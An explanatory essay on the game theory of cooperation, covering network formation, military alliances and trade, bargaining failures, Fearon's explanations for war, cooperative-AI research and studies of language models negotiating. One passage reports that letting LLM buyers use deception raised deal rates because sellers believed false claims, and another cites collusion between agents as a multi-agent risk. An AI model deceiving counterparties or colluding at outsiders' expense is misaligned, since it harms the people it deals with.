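If five agents form a ring, with k still at 0.55, each has two direct contacts and two indirect ones, worth 1.5 in total. Subtracting 0.55 for each of its two links leaves 0.4. An agent who cuts a link saves 0.55 but loses 0.5625 because two of its contacts become more distant. The ring is therefore stable, with a total payoff of 2. A star would need one link fewer and give a total payoff of 2.6, but its centre would have a payoff of -0.2 and would cut its links.

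### When links harm outsiders

Agents can also form too many links because links harm people outside them. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, researchers divide their time equally among joint projects. If two researchers have m and n projects, each gets 1/m + 1/n + 1/(mn) from the one they share. Four researchers working in two separate pairs get 3 each.

If a member of one pair starts a project with a member of the other, those two get 3.25 each, while the partners they now neglect get 2 instead of 3. The neglected partners then have reason to find new projects too. The only stable network is the one in which all four work with each other, and each gets 2.33.

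### Can a better division fix it?

Jackson and Wolinsky proved that no reasonable rule for dividing what the agents earn guarantees that at least one of the most productive networks is stable. They required the rule to treat agents in the same position alike, and to divide whatever a connected group earns among that group's own members.

Suppose a linked pair earns 10 points, three agents in a star earn 11, and three in a triangle earn 10. The star earns the most. A pair splits its earnings equally, so the centre of the star must get at least 5, or it will cut one link and get 5 from the remaining pair. That leaves at most 6 for the two ends, or 3 each. Each agent would get 3.33 in a triangle, so the two ends link to each other and total earnings fall from 11 to 10.

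The star would be stable if all three agents always shared the total equally, whatever the network. The centre would then get 3.67 from the star and only 3.33 after cutting a link. But the two agents who were still linked would have to give a third of their earnings to the agent they had no link to, and nothing in the model would make them do so when they could keep 5 each.

### When payments help

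A less demanding remedy is for agents to pay their own partners. In the three-agent star at k = 0.55, the centre loses 0.05 on each link, so it will keep a link if the outer agent pays it at least that much. Each outer agent can pay up to 0.2 without ending up with a loss. If each pays 0.1, all three agents get 0.1 and none wants to change anything. The payments can also be self-enforcing if the relationship continues, since the centre can cut off anyone who stops paying.

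Bargaining over payments can also do harm. At k = 0.3, the star is stable without any payments, with 0.4 for the centre and 0.45 for each end. Suppose the agents now bargain, and both sides of each link gain equally from it. Jackson and Wolinsky's formula then has each end pay the centre a third of a², or about 0.083, which leaves the end with 0.367. The ends can get 0.4 each if they link to each other and stop paying, so they do, and the total falls from 1.3 to 1.2. The centre would have kept its position by asking each end for less than 0.05.

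An employer may even prefer the less productive arrangement. In a version of the model where workers bargain with a firm over wages, the firm's profit at k = 0.3 is 0.40 with a triangle and 0.39 with a star, because the worker at the centre of a star can demand a higher wage.

A star can survive even when agents pay for position. In *Structural holes in social networks*, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) study agents who share the gains from every exchange with any go-betweens. Some agents form links to become go-betweens, and others to avoid paying them. The main result is that a star still forms, with one agent handling all exchanges between the others.

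Payments between partners can't help when the benefit goes to someone with no link to either. Suppose a link between Ann and Bob would lose each of them 1 point but bring Cara 3. The link would add a point overall, but no payment between Ann and Bob could make both want it. If Cara paid each of them 1.2 points, all three would gain.

In *The formation of networks with transfers among players* (2004), Bloch and Jackson found that when agents can pay only their own partners, inefficient networks are often the only equilibria. Such payments can support an efficient network if links never benefit outsiders and a technical condition on how their values combine also holds. If agents can also subsidise other agents' links, the technical condition alone is enough. Bloch and Jackson also consider letting agents pay others not to link. The agent at the centre of the star at k = 0.3 could pay those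 at the ends not to link with each other.

### Links that need only one side's decision

*A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000) studies links that one agent can create alone. The agent that starts a link bears its whole cost, and the other agent can't refuse it. Since no link needs a partner's agreement, it is enough to check whether any single agent would change its own links, so Nash equilibrium is the natural test of stability.

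The difference is clearest when information flows only to the agent who pays for the link. Suppose each agent reached is worth 0.5, however many steps away it is, and a link costs 0.55. If A links to B, B to C and C to A, each pays for one link and reaches two other agents, for a net payoff of 0.45. No agent can do better by cutting or moving its link. The empty network is also an equilibrium, because a first link would bring 0.5 and cost 0.55.

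In an earlier working paper, Bala and Goyal proved that a process in which agents keep revising their links always ends in a wheel like this one or in the empty network. For the main range of costs they studied, the wheel is also the only efficient pattern. Unlike the agent at the centre of a star, no agent in a wheel has to pay for several links to connect the others.

One-sided links are a good model of following someone's published work, where the other person doesn't have to do anything, but a poor model of exchanging favours or sharing a harvest, where a neighbour can refuse to help.

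### What pairwise stability leaves out

Pairwise stability only rules out gains from one change at a time, so a network can look more secure than it is. The four researchers who all work together get 2.33 each, and none gains by dropping a single project. But two of them could keep their shared project, drop all their others at once, and get 3 each. Jackson and Wolinsky note that if pairs can do this, the co-author model has no stable network.

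Larger groups may also want to act together. With five agents and k = 0.55, the empty network is pairwise stable because the first two agents to link would each lose 0.05. If all five could agree at once, they would form the ring and get 0.4 each.

Agents who look ahead might reach the ring without a group agreement, by accepting a small loss on the first link because they expect others to follow. Looking ahead can also stop links from forming. In the earlier case, a pair earns 10, a star 11 and a triangle 10. If the two sides of each link gain equally from it, Ann and Bob get 5 each when only they are linked. If Bob adds a link to Cara, he becomes the centre of a star and gets 7, while Ann and Cara get 2 each. A short-sighted Bob adds the link, but Ann and Cara then link to each other and everyone gets 3.33, which is less than the 5 Bob started with.

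If Bob foresees this, he turns Cara away and keeps his 5, and so does Ann. Pairwise stability predicts a triangle, but farsighted players stop at one link. Players in Aumann and Myerson's model look ahead in this way. The simpler assumption that players don't look ahead may suit large networks better, since few people can work out how everyone else will respond to a new link.

Jackson and Wolinsky deliberately chose a weak test of stability. A stronger test would leave fewer stable networks, so their finding that stability and efficiency can conflict would still hold.

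### Cooperation inside the link

In a prisoner's dilemma, the value of a link depends on what the partners do after forming it, whereas in all these calculations it is fixed beforehand. Hume's two farmers can each get 2 points a round by hiring a labourer instead, so they will form a link only if both expect cooperation.

Suppose each farmer can end the link after any round and hire a labourer from then on. A cheat then falls back on 2 points a round instead of P, so the grim-trigger condition becomes

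δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − outside option) = 2/3.

Without an outside option, δ only had to reach 1/2. A farmer with a labourer to fall back on loses less by cheating, so the farmers have to be more patient. At δ = 0.6 they could cooperate if neither could leave, but because either can, they don't form the link.

Even at δ = 3/4, each farmer needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. A lasting cooperative link is worth 12, and never forming one is worth 8. A farmer who cooperates with a cheat and then leaves gets 0 in the first round and payoffs worth 6 afterwards. He should therefore agree to the link only if he thinks the neighbour will cooperate with probability at least 1/3. He can't judge this from the neighbour's eagerness to form the link, because a cheat would get 11 from it and would be eager too.

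Some models include both how agents choose partners and how partners treat each other. In *Efficient partnership formation in networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Manea, 2019), refusing a favour automatically ends the link, and players do the first favour only if they would otherwise risk ending up alone.

In *Evolution of cooperative networks* (Pandey, 2021), each agent chooses separately, for each other agent, whether to cooperate. A cooperative link forms when two agents choose to cooperate with each other. The link is worth more to an agent whose partner can see that agent cooperating with others. The payoffs are those of a stag hunt, apart from the cost of cooperating. Everyone starts by refusing to cooperate, so the process needs a few altruists who cooperate whatever others do.

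If mutual cooperation is worth 3 before any gain from reputation, and taking help without returning it is worth 1, an agent will return one altruist's help only if the burden of cooperating is at most 2. With two altruists who cooperate with each other, the limit rises to 5, because each can see the agent helping the other. A small cooperative group can therefore attract agents who would not have cooperated with any one of its members alone. But these agents respond only to the previous round and don't consider whether a partner might cheat them later.

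### Why military alliances break down

Countries also choose their allies and can leave them. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, adapt pairwise stability to alliances. In their model, an alliance has a small cost and lets two countries coordinate in war. A country can attack with any of its allies, and the target's remaining allies defend it. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ (gamma) times the defenders', so defence has the advantage when γ is above 1.

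A network of alliances is war-stable if no country is open to a successful attack, no two countries could make such an attack possible by allying, and either partner in any alliance would become vulnerable without it.

With three or more countries, no network with any alliances can meet all three conditions. Suppose A pays for an alliance with B. A must need it, so if A lost B's help, some group led by C could defeat A. B and C can't already be allies, or C could have brought B into the attack and defeated A. But they can form an alliance now. If B changes sides, A loses a defender and faces a stronger attack, and B and C can share the spoils. A country therefore pays only for an ally whose loss would let an enemy defeat it, and that enemy gains by recruiting the ally.

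The only possible exception is a world with no alliances, which is stable only if the weakest country could hold off the two strongest. With three equally strong countries and γ = 1.5, any two can defeat the third, so even that world is unstable.

The theorem holds for any distribution of military strength, including one in which only some countries have nuclear weapons. But it depends on who can join an attack. If all attackers must be allied with one another, and attack has the advantage, some networks with many countries are stable. Jackson and Nei do not require this, and they defend their looser rule with data on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. In most of these wars, neither side was a group of three or more countries all allied with each other.

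### What trade adds

The instability comes partly from countries dropping allies they don't need for defence. Trade gives allies another reason to stay together, and the extra alliances make everyone harder to attack. A country also loses trade if it helps conquer a trading partner.

Jackson and Nei consider a case in which all countries are alike and each does best with ten trading partners, who are also its allies. If no two countries have more than two allies in common, the network is stable whenever γ is at least 11/7 (about 1.57), however valuable the spoils of war. Overlapping alliances are more dangerous, because a country's own allies can combine against it.

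If the spoils are small enough, the pattern of alliances no longer matters. Suppose a country loses 3 points when it loses a trading partner. Two countries that conquer a shared partner then gain nothing overall if the spoils are worth 6 points or less, and larger groups divide the same spoils among more members. A country's own trading partners therefore have nothing to gain by conquering it, and a γ of 11/9, or about 1.22, is enough.

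### Did trade bring peace?

History broadly fits the model. Between 1816 and 1950, a country had 2.5 alliances on average, and an alliance had a 70 percent chance of lasting another five years. After 1950, the average rose to 10.5 alliances, and the chance of lasting another five years rose to 95 percent. Wars per pair of countries per year fell by more than 90 percent, from 0.00056 in 1820–1959 to 0.00005 in 1960–2000.

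That last comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the number of countries rose from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, which added many pairs too far apart to be likely to fight. Wars per country fell by two thirds, and military disputes per pair, including those short of war, fell by half.

The timing also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on trade. According to Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade*, exports reached 12 percent of world output in 1913, just before the First World War, fell to 7 percent by 1950 and did not return to 12 percent until 1973. Jackson and Nei therefore looked at the number of trading partners per country, which rose from about three in 1870 to between 17 and 34, depending on the definition.

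They also compared neighbouring countries between 1950 and 2000 and found that pairs that traded more were much less likely to be at war. But war disrupts trade, so a better test is whether trade predicts new wars. The estimated effect on new wars was only a third as large, and it was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for correlation between observations of the same pair in different years. Countries that traded more with their allies were also less often at war, but this result was no longer significant when they compared the same country over time.

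Other studies disagree about whether trade makes conflict more or less likely. Jackson and Nei cite work on 1870–1938 in which very close economic ties sometimes went with more conflict. They also cite a study of 1950–2000, which found that two countries were less likely to have a military dispute if they traded more with each other, but more likely to if one of them traded more with other countries. We might expect this if a country with many other partners has less to lose by fighting any one of them.

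Jackson and Nei say that the correlation does not show that trade caused the peace. Nuclear weapons, rising incomes and the spread of democracy came in the same decades, and peace itself encourages trade. Yet the Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes them as writing that, for the alliances they analysed, "trade motives are essential to avoiding wars and sustaining stable networks".

This is too strong even as a reading of their model. The calculations require only that allies gain something from each other in peacetime and lose it if they fight. Aid or shared technology would have the same effect in the equations as trade.

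## Why do negotiations fail when both sides would gain?

A negotiated link needs agreed terms as well as two willing partners. Two farmers may both want to exchange help but disagree about how many days each should work. If they can't settle this, they lose the link, even though many terms would have left both better off.

Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. The two sides have something to gain by agreeing, but each would like a different agreement.

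### How a deal divides the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two equally skilled bargainers should expect if each knows exactly what the other wants. He set some conditions for a reasonable answer. No other deal should be better for both. If the two are in the same position, they should gain equally. Taking away deals they would not have chosen should make no difference, and neither should the units in which we measure each side's satisfaction. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the deal with the largest value of

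(A's payoff − A's outside option) × (B's payoff − B's outside option).

Suppose A and B can share 10 units if they agree, but A gets 1 and B gets 3 if they don't. Agreeing adds 6 units in total. The product of their gains is largest when each gains 3, so A gets 4 and B gets 6. That product is 9. If they split the 10 units equally, A gains 4 and B gains 2, and the product is 8.

The gains can be unequal if the bargainers have no money. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own small things that they value differently. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. If they could also pay each other, and a point were worth the same amount of money to both, Bill would keep the ball, which he values more than Jack does, and pay Jack the equivalent of 5 points. Each would then gain 9.

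Nash's rule describes the deal but not how the two reach it. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which two players take turns proposing a split until one of them accepts. Let x be the share a player can expect when it is its turn to propose. Anyone who refuses an offer gets to propose in the next round, so refusing is worth δx today. The first proposer must therefore offer δx and can keep the rest, which means that x = 1 − δx, or

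x = 1/(1 + δ).

With 10 units to share and δ = 3/4, the first proposer gets 5.71 and the other player 4.29. At δ = 0.99 the first proposer gets 5.03, so going first hardly matters when both are patient. Being more patient than the other side matters a lot. If one player's δ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.8, the more patient player gets 7.14 units when proposing first and still gets 6.43 when proposing second.

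### When a better alternative improves the terms

In Nash's formula, every improvement in B's outside option gets B a better deal, but in Rubinstein's model it may make no difference. Suppose both players are very patient, so that each would get about 5 of the 10 units. B can threaten to leave for an alternative worth 3, but A knows that B would rather stay and take 5. The threat works only if the alternative is worth more than 5, and then A only has to match it.

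With A's outside option fixed at 1, the two approaches give these splits:

| B's outside option | Nash's formula (A, B) | Patient players, B free to leave (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |
| 7 | 2, 8 | 3, 7 |

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) reports a laboratory test of how outside options affect bargaining. The prediction that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would take it did well compared with the conventional use of Nash's formula.

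The right approach depends on whether a party can use its alternative during the talks or only by ending them. Suppose two farmers can earn 6 points a round between them by cooperating, and can transfer corn afterwards to divide the gains as they agree. Without a deal, one could get 2 by hiring a labourer, and the other, with no labourer, would get 1. If the labourer can work while the farmers are still haggling, his employer is in no hurry, and Nash's formula gives that farmer 3.5 points and the other 2.5. If hiring the labourer would end the talks, the threat to hire him is empty, because an equal split already gives each farmer 3.

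More partners can also make the result harder to predict. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. If the object is worth 10 to one buyer and 7 to the other, the rule in the right-hand column of the table predicts that patient players will agree on a sale to the first buyer at 7. But Abreu and Manea also find equilibria in which the seller gets any price from 5 to 10. In some equilibria, the players waste time or the object goes to the buyer who values it less, even though everyone knows what it is worth to each buyer.

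### Hiding what a deal is worth

Negotiations can fail because usually only the seller knows the lowest price she would take, and only the buyer knows the highest he would pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied this situation when nobody can be sure in advance which of the two values the object more. They proved that no way of bargaining can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values it more, if both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider subsidises them.

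Deals that would benefit both sides fail because each side gains by bluffing. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an object at anything from $0 to $120, with every amount equally likely. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 30 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 10. A seller who values the object at $60 therefore asks for $70, and a buyer who values it at $84 offers $66. They don't trade, although any price between $60 and $84 would have benefited both.

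An honest seller would do worse. If she asked for $60, she would sell more often but at lower prices, and her expected gain would be $2.81, compared with $3.75 if she asked for $70.

With these strategies, the two trade only when the buyer's value is at least $30 higher than the seller's. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 percent of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are those with small gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other way of bargaining could bring larger average gains in this example. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen only by paying a subsidy of at least $20 per negotiation, which is as much as the buyer and seller could expect to gain from trading.

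Bluffing here is much like defection. If both were always honest, each would gain $10 on average, compared with $8.44 when both bluff. But if one is honest, the other gains more by bluffing.

The result depends on how uncertain the two are. If every seller's value is below $50 and every buyer's is above $60, a fixed price of $55 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example where the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, even though neither knows who values the object more. The fixed price stops working if each value in between has even a small chance of occurring.

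### Why fight when a deal would be cheaper?

A buyer and seller who fail to agree on a price lose only the gain they would have made, but countries that fail to agree may fight, and then both lose something they already had. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would let this happen.

Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and the winner takes everything, but fighting costs each side 0.1. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, both sides prefer any split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B.

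Any positive cost of fighting creates some room for a deal. An explanation of war must therefore show why the countries didn't agree on a split and avoid those costs. It isn't enough that no world government stops them, or that both expect to gain more than they lose.

Negotiations may fail because the two sides can't divide what they want. Two princes cannot both have the throne of Spain. Fearon thought this was rarely the real obstacle, since countries can pay each other or link one dispute to another. He mentioned Mafia bosses who avoided wars between their families by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

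Excessive optimism could also prevent a deal. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.6 and B thinks it would win with probability 0.7, A will insist on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6, which adds up to 1.1 when there is only 1 to divide. But Fearon argues that rational leaders would disagree like this only if each knew something the other didn't. By sharing what they knew, they could agree on the odds and avoid war. He therefore concentrates on what stops them from sharing it.

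### How bluffing leads to war

Suppose fighting would cost B either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B must accept it or fight. If A asks for 0.7, B will accept in either case. If A asks for 0.9, B will accept only if its cost is 0.3. Let w be the probability that it is. By asking for 0.9, A can expect

0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w,

which is more than 0.7 if w is above 1/2. At w = 0.6, A does best to ask for 0.9, although this means a 40 percent chance of war.

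B could tell A that its cost is low. But B would say this even if its cost were high, because A would respond by asking for 0.7 instead of 0.9, and B would get 0.3 instead of 0.1. A therefore learns nothing from the claim, just as a player learns nothing from a promise to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to exaggerate. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

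A country may also have good reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians might have compromised if they had known about the improvement, but they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and proof would have revealed Japan's plans.

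Leaders can make a threat more believable by doing something they would avoid if they were bluffing, such as mobilising troops. But these actions are often convincing because they make war more likely.

### How shifting power leads to war

Two sides may fight even if neither has private information. Suppose the disputed territory yields 1 point a round and δ is 0.9, so owning all of it forever is worth 10 points. Each side loses 1 point in a war, and the winner keeps the territory. If they fight now, A wins with probability 0.6. From the next round on, A will be stronger and would win with probability 0.8.

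If they fight now, A can expect 5 points and B can expect 3. If they agreed to split the territory 60–40 forever, A would get 6 and B would get 4. But in the next round A could demand 90 percent. B would have to give in, since fighting then would bring it only 1 point, no more than it would get by keeping the remaining tenth. Even if A let B have everything in the first round, B could expect only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points from staying at peace, so it attacks now for an expected 3.

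In Fearon's model, B attacks whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later. With these numbers, it is enough for A's chance to rise from 0.6 to about 0.68. B doesn't need to fear an attack. It fights because of the terms it would have to accept later in order to keep the peace.

This is a commitment problem, meaning that a deal fails because one side will have a reason to break it and can't prove that it won't. Hume's farmers faced the same problem when only one harvest lay ahead. The threat of retaliation can solve it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not here, because B's power to retaliate shrinks just when A begins to gain by breaking the deal. A could reassure B by giving up part of what makes it stronger, or both could look for someone to enforce the deal.

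The likeness to the prisoner's dilemma is even closer when there is a large advantage in striking first. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, and fighting still does each side as much harm as losing 0.1 of the territory. A would attack unless it had at least 0.65 of the territory, and B would attack unless it had at least 0.45. No split gives them both enough, so at least one side would gain by attacking, whatever they had agreed. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help because the one who is shot can't retaliate. But Fearon doubts that this has often caused war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

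### What AI researchers took from this

Allan Dafoe and colleagues brought much of this theory into AI research with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). A summary published by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, defines problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. The paper examines how AI could help both people and machines solve such problems. It sorts the skills needed into four groups: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. Better communication would help most when negotiations fail because of private information, and better ways of making commitments would help when they fail because of shifting power.

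Jesse Clifton's agenda of the same year, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, looks for ways to prevent a narrower danger, conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It draws on international relations as well as game theory and machine learning, and Fearon's influence is clear. In a reply to a reader of the version credited to the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton explains that a country losing power may start a war even when both sides are fully informed and can divide what they are fighting over.

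Julian Stastny and colleagues described a different obstacle in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Two agents may each want a fair deal but disagree about what is fair. Each has a welfare function, a rule for ranking the deals that would benefit both.

In Bill and Jack's barter, an agent following Nash's rule would propose gains of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack. An agent maximizing the total gain would let Bill keep the ball, for gains of 14 and 4. An agent maximizing the smaller of the two gains would let Jack keep the toy, for gains of 8 and 6. All three deals are much better than no deal, but if the two agents insist on different rules, both will gain nothing.

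Stastny and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise when agents want exactly the same thing, or in simple social dilemmas. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 table, for instance, the two players are in identical positions, so 3 points each is the obvious fair outcome. Agents trained only on games like this could learn to cooperate reliably in them but still fail when their positions differ, as they usually do in real negotiations.

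In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict between agents with different goals from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and collusion, in which agents cooperate at the expense of outsiders. They also list seven factors that make these failures more likely. Two of them, information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, closely match Fearon's two explanations for war. The list also includes factors that a model of two countries leaves out, such as the networks that connect agents and the pressures that select some agents over others.

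The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's work to the countries developing AI. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one country develops an AI far more capable than people. A rival might attack while it still could. The argument is sound if leaders expect AI to change the balance of power quickly and permanently, and if war would do the attacker little enough damage. In the example above, B would choose peace if the damage to it from war exceeded 3 points, because A could then satisfy it by giving up the territory for one round. War between countries with nuclear weapons could easily do that much damage.

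### How often language models reach a deal

Language models usually agree when both sides can gain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) had models bargain as buyers and sellers who did not know each other's valuations. When a deal that would benefit both sides existed, OpenAI's o3 reached one in 98.0 percent of negotiations as the buyer and 95.6 percent as the seller, averaged over five opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one in 96.7 percent as the buyer and 91.7 percent as the seller, the lowest rate among the sellers.

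These rates are far above the 56 percent of worthwhile trades completed in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models could make offers over several rounds and the number of worthwhile deals that must fail depends on how the values vary. Still, the models may also hold out less than the bargainers in the theory.

Models that conceded slowly tended to get better terms. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67 percent of the remaining gains each round and got only 24.3 percent of the total. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded 43 percent a round and got 72.6 percent. Even if we count its failed negotiations as zero, it averaged about two thirds of the gains, so conceding slowly was worth the lost deals. This roughly matches Rubinstein's model, in which the more patient player gets more.

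A high opening price did not necessarily prevent agreement either. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, yet o3 reached more deals than any of them.

In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents were about as likely to find an efficient deal whether the possible gain was large or small, though they often took longer than they needed to.

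### Alternatives, lies and instructions

Outside options affect language models much as they affect people. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) tested models in several kinds of market and found that every model did worse as a buyer when it had no other seller to turn to. Buyers who started with a bad opinion of the seller also reached fewer deals.

More surprisingly, the agreement rate rose by 10.6 percentage points when buyers could use deception. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theory, bluffing makes deals fail. The results probably differ because sellers in the theory expect buyers to bluff, whereas a model acting as the seller may accept a buyer's false claims and lower its price. If so, the advantage of deception should shrink once sellers learn to be suspicious. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports exactly the same increase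 and contains much of the same text, so we should not count it as a second confirmation.

In both papers, most models also agreed more often with opponents from the same family, such as two Gemini models. Models from the same family may negotiate in similar ways, or perhaps have similar ideas about what is fair. If so, Stastny and colleagues' argument would apply most to agents built by different companies.

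The instructions given to an agent matter too. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The organisers used GPT-4.5 to score how much each prompt stressed dominance. When dominant agents reached a deal, they won more points for themselves but created less value together with their partner. Warmth was also important to success, which the paper compares to how well "nice" strategies did in Axelrod's tournaments. But people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways, so we can't tell from the competition how much warmth itself helped.

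### Does a stronger model get a better deal?

The evidence on whether larger models bargain better is mixed. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which studied agents haggling over consumer goods, found that they do. It also found that the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's. The MERIT paper found a clear advantage for size only among the Gemini models.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that a stronger model doesn't necessarily earn more as a buyer. GPT-5.2 split the gains more evenly, leaving more for the seller. When there was more to gain, the buyer's share rose for GPT-5 mini and especially for GPT-4o mini, but stayed fairly steady for GPT-5.2. A model's strength therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard it will bargain, which may depend more on what its developers trained it to treat as reasonable.

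The most realistic test was Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded real goods belonging to the company's San Francisco employees for a week in December 2025. The agents acted for people who had told them in an interview what they wanted and at what prices. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, people represented by Claude Opus 4.5 did better financially than those with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Many people with the weaker agent didn't notice they had done worse, so they would have had no reason to ask for a better one. This was a single market with two models from one company, and stronger models have appeared since.

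## What makes an agreement binding?

Hume's farmers could exchange promises, but with only one harvest ahead neither had a reason to keep them. To make their agreement binding, they would need something besides goodwill, such as a court that enforces payments, a go-between who acts for both sides, or a computer program that neither side can change once the other has read it.

### Contracts

Suppose two players sign a contract before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator 3 points. The payoffs become:

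| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Row now gets 3 by cooperating, whatever Column does, and 2 or 1 by defecting. Cooperation strictly dominates for both players, so they cooperate and nobody has to pay. Both want to sign, since without the contract they would get 1 each. Row doesn't need to trust Column, because if Column defected, the payment would make up Row's whole loss. A fine paid to the court would also deter defection, but it would leave the victim with 0.

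The payment has to be more than 2 points, which is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Suppose it is only 1.5. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. The contract therefore makes cooperation the better response to a defector, but defection is still the better response to a cooperator.

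### Promises that only one side makes

A contract needs both players to agree. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) asked what happens if each player can instead commit to payments without the other's consent.

At first this seems to work just as well. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 points for cooperating. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 3 points whether it cooperates or defects. If the partner defects, the player gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is never worse than defecting.

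But Row can do better with a different promise. Suppose Column still offers Row 2 points for cooperating, while Row promises Column 1.1 points for each player who cooperates, Row included. The payoffs are then:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| **Row defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Row will defect whatever Column does. Column can foresee this and cooperates, because cooperating earns Column 1.1 points and defecting earns 1. Row ends up with 3.9 points instead of 3, and the total falls from 6 to 5.

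Row does this because it would give up 2 points by cooperating in return for Column's cooperation. It gives up less by compensating Column for the 1 point that Column loses by cooperating with a defector. Row also promises to transfer points to Column if Row itself cooperates. This would hand back part of the reward Column offered for Row's cooperation, so the reward no longer tempts Row.

If only one player could make promises, that player could get almost 4 points in this way. Jackson and Wilkie prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium in definite promises and moves only if each player gets at least as much as they could by being the only one to promise. Here the two players would need 8 points between them, but they can get at most 6. Mutual cooperation therefore fails even though the promises are binding, cost nothing to make, and are fully visible to both players.

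The result depends on the payoffs. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player gives up 1 point by cooperating and would have to transfer 1 point to get the partner to cooperate while the player defects. Because the transfer is no smaller than the loss from cooperating, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium by Jackson and Wilkie's test. Jackson and Wilkie also find that promises work better among three or more players.

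An obvious remedy is to require both sides to accept a contract before it takes effect. Column would then refuse Row's scheme and hold out for a better one. Jackson and Wilkie expected people to develop institutions like this, including limits on the contracts they may write, wherever one-sided promises fail.

### Unequal contracts and threats

Mutual consent guarantees only that each side does at least as well as it would without the contract. Suppose Row can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It proposes the 3-point penalty for lone defection, plus a fixed fee of 1.9 points from Column to Row. Column gets 1.1 points by signing and 1 by refusing, so it signs. Both then cooperate, and Row gets 4.9 of the 6 total points.

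Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added contracts to games between reinforcement learners. Their theorem covers games in which each move can change the situation the players face next and everyone can see that situation. If the agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the largest possible total payoff. This guarantee is much stronger than the folk theorem, under which permanent defection always remains an equilibrium. But it does not determine how the agents divide the total, and learning agents may never find an equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues had practical difficulties training agents with contracts, and devised a training method that led to high total payoffs in several social dilemmas.

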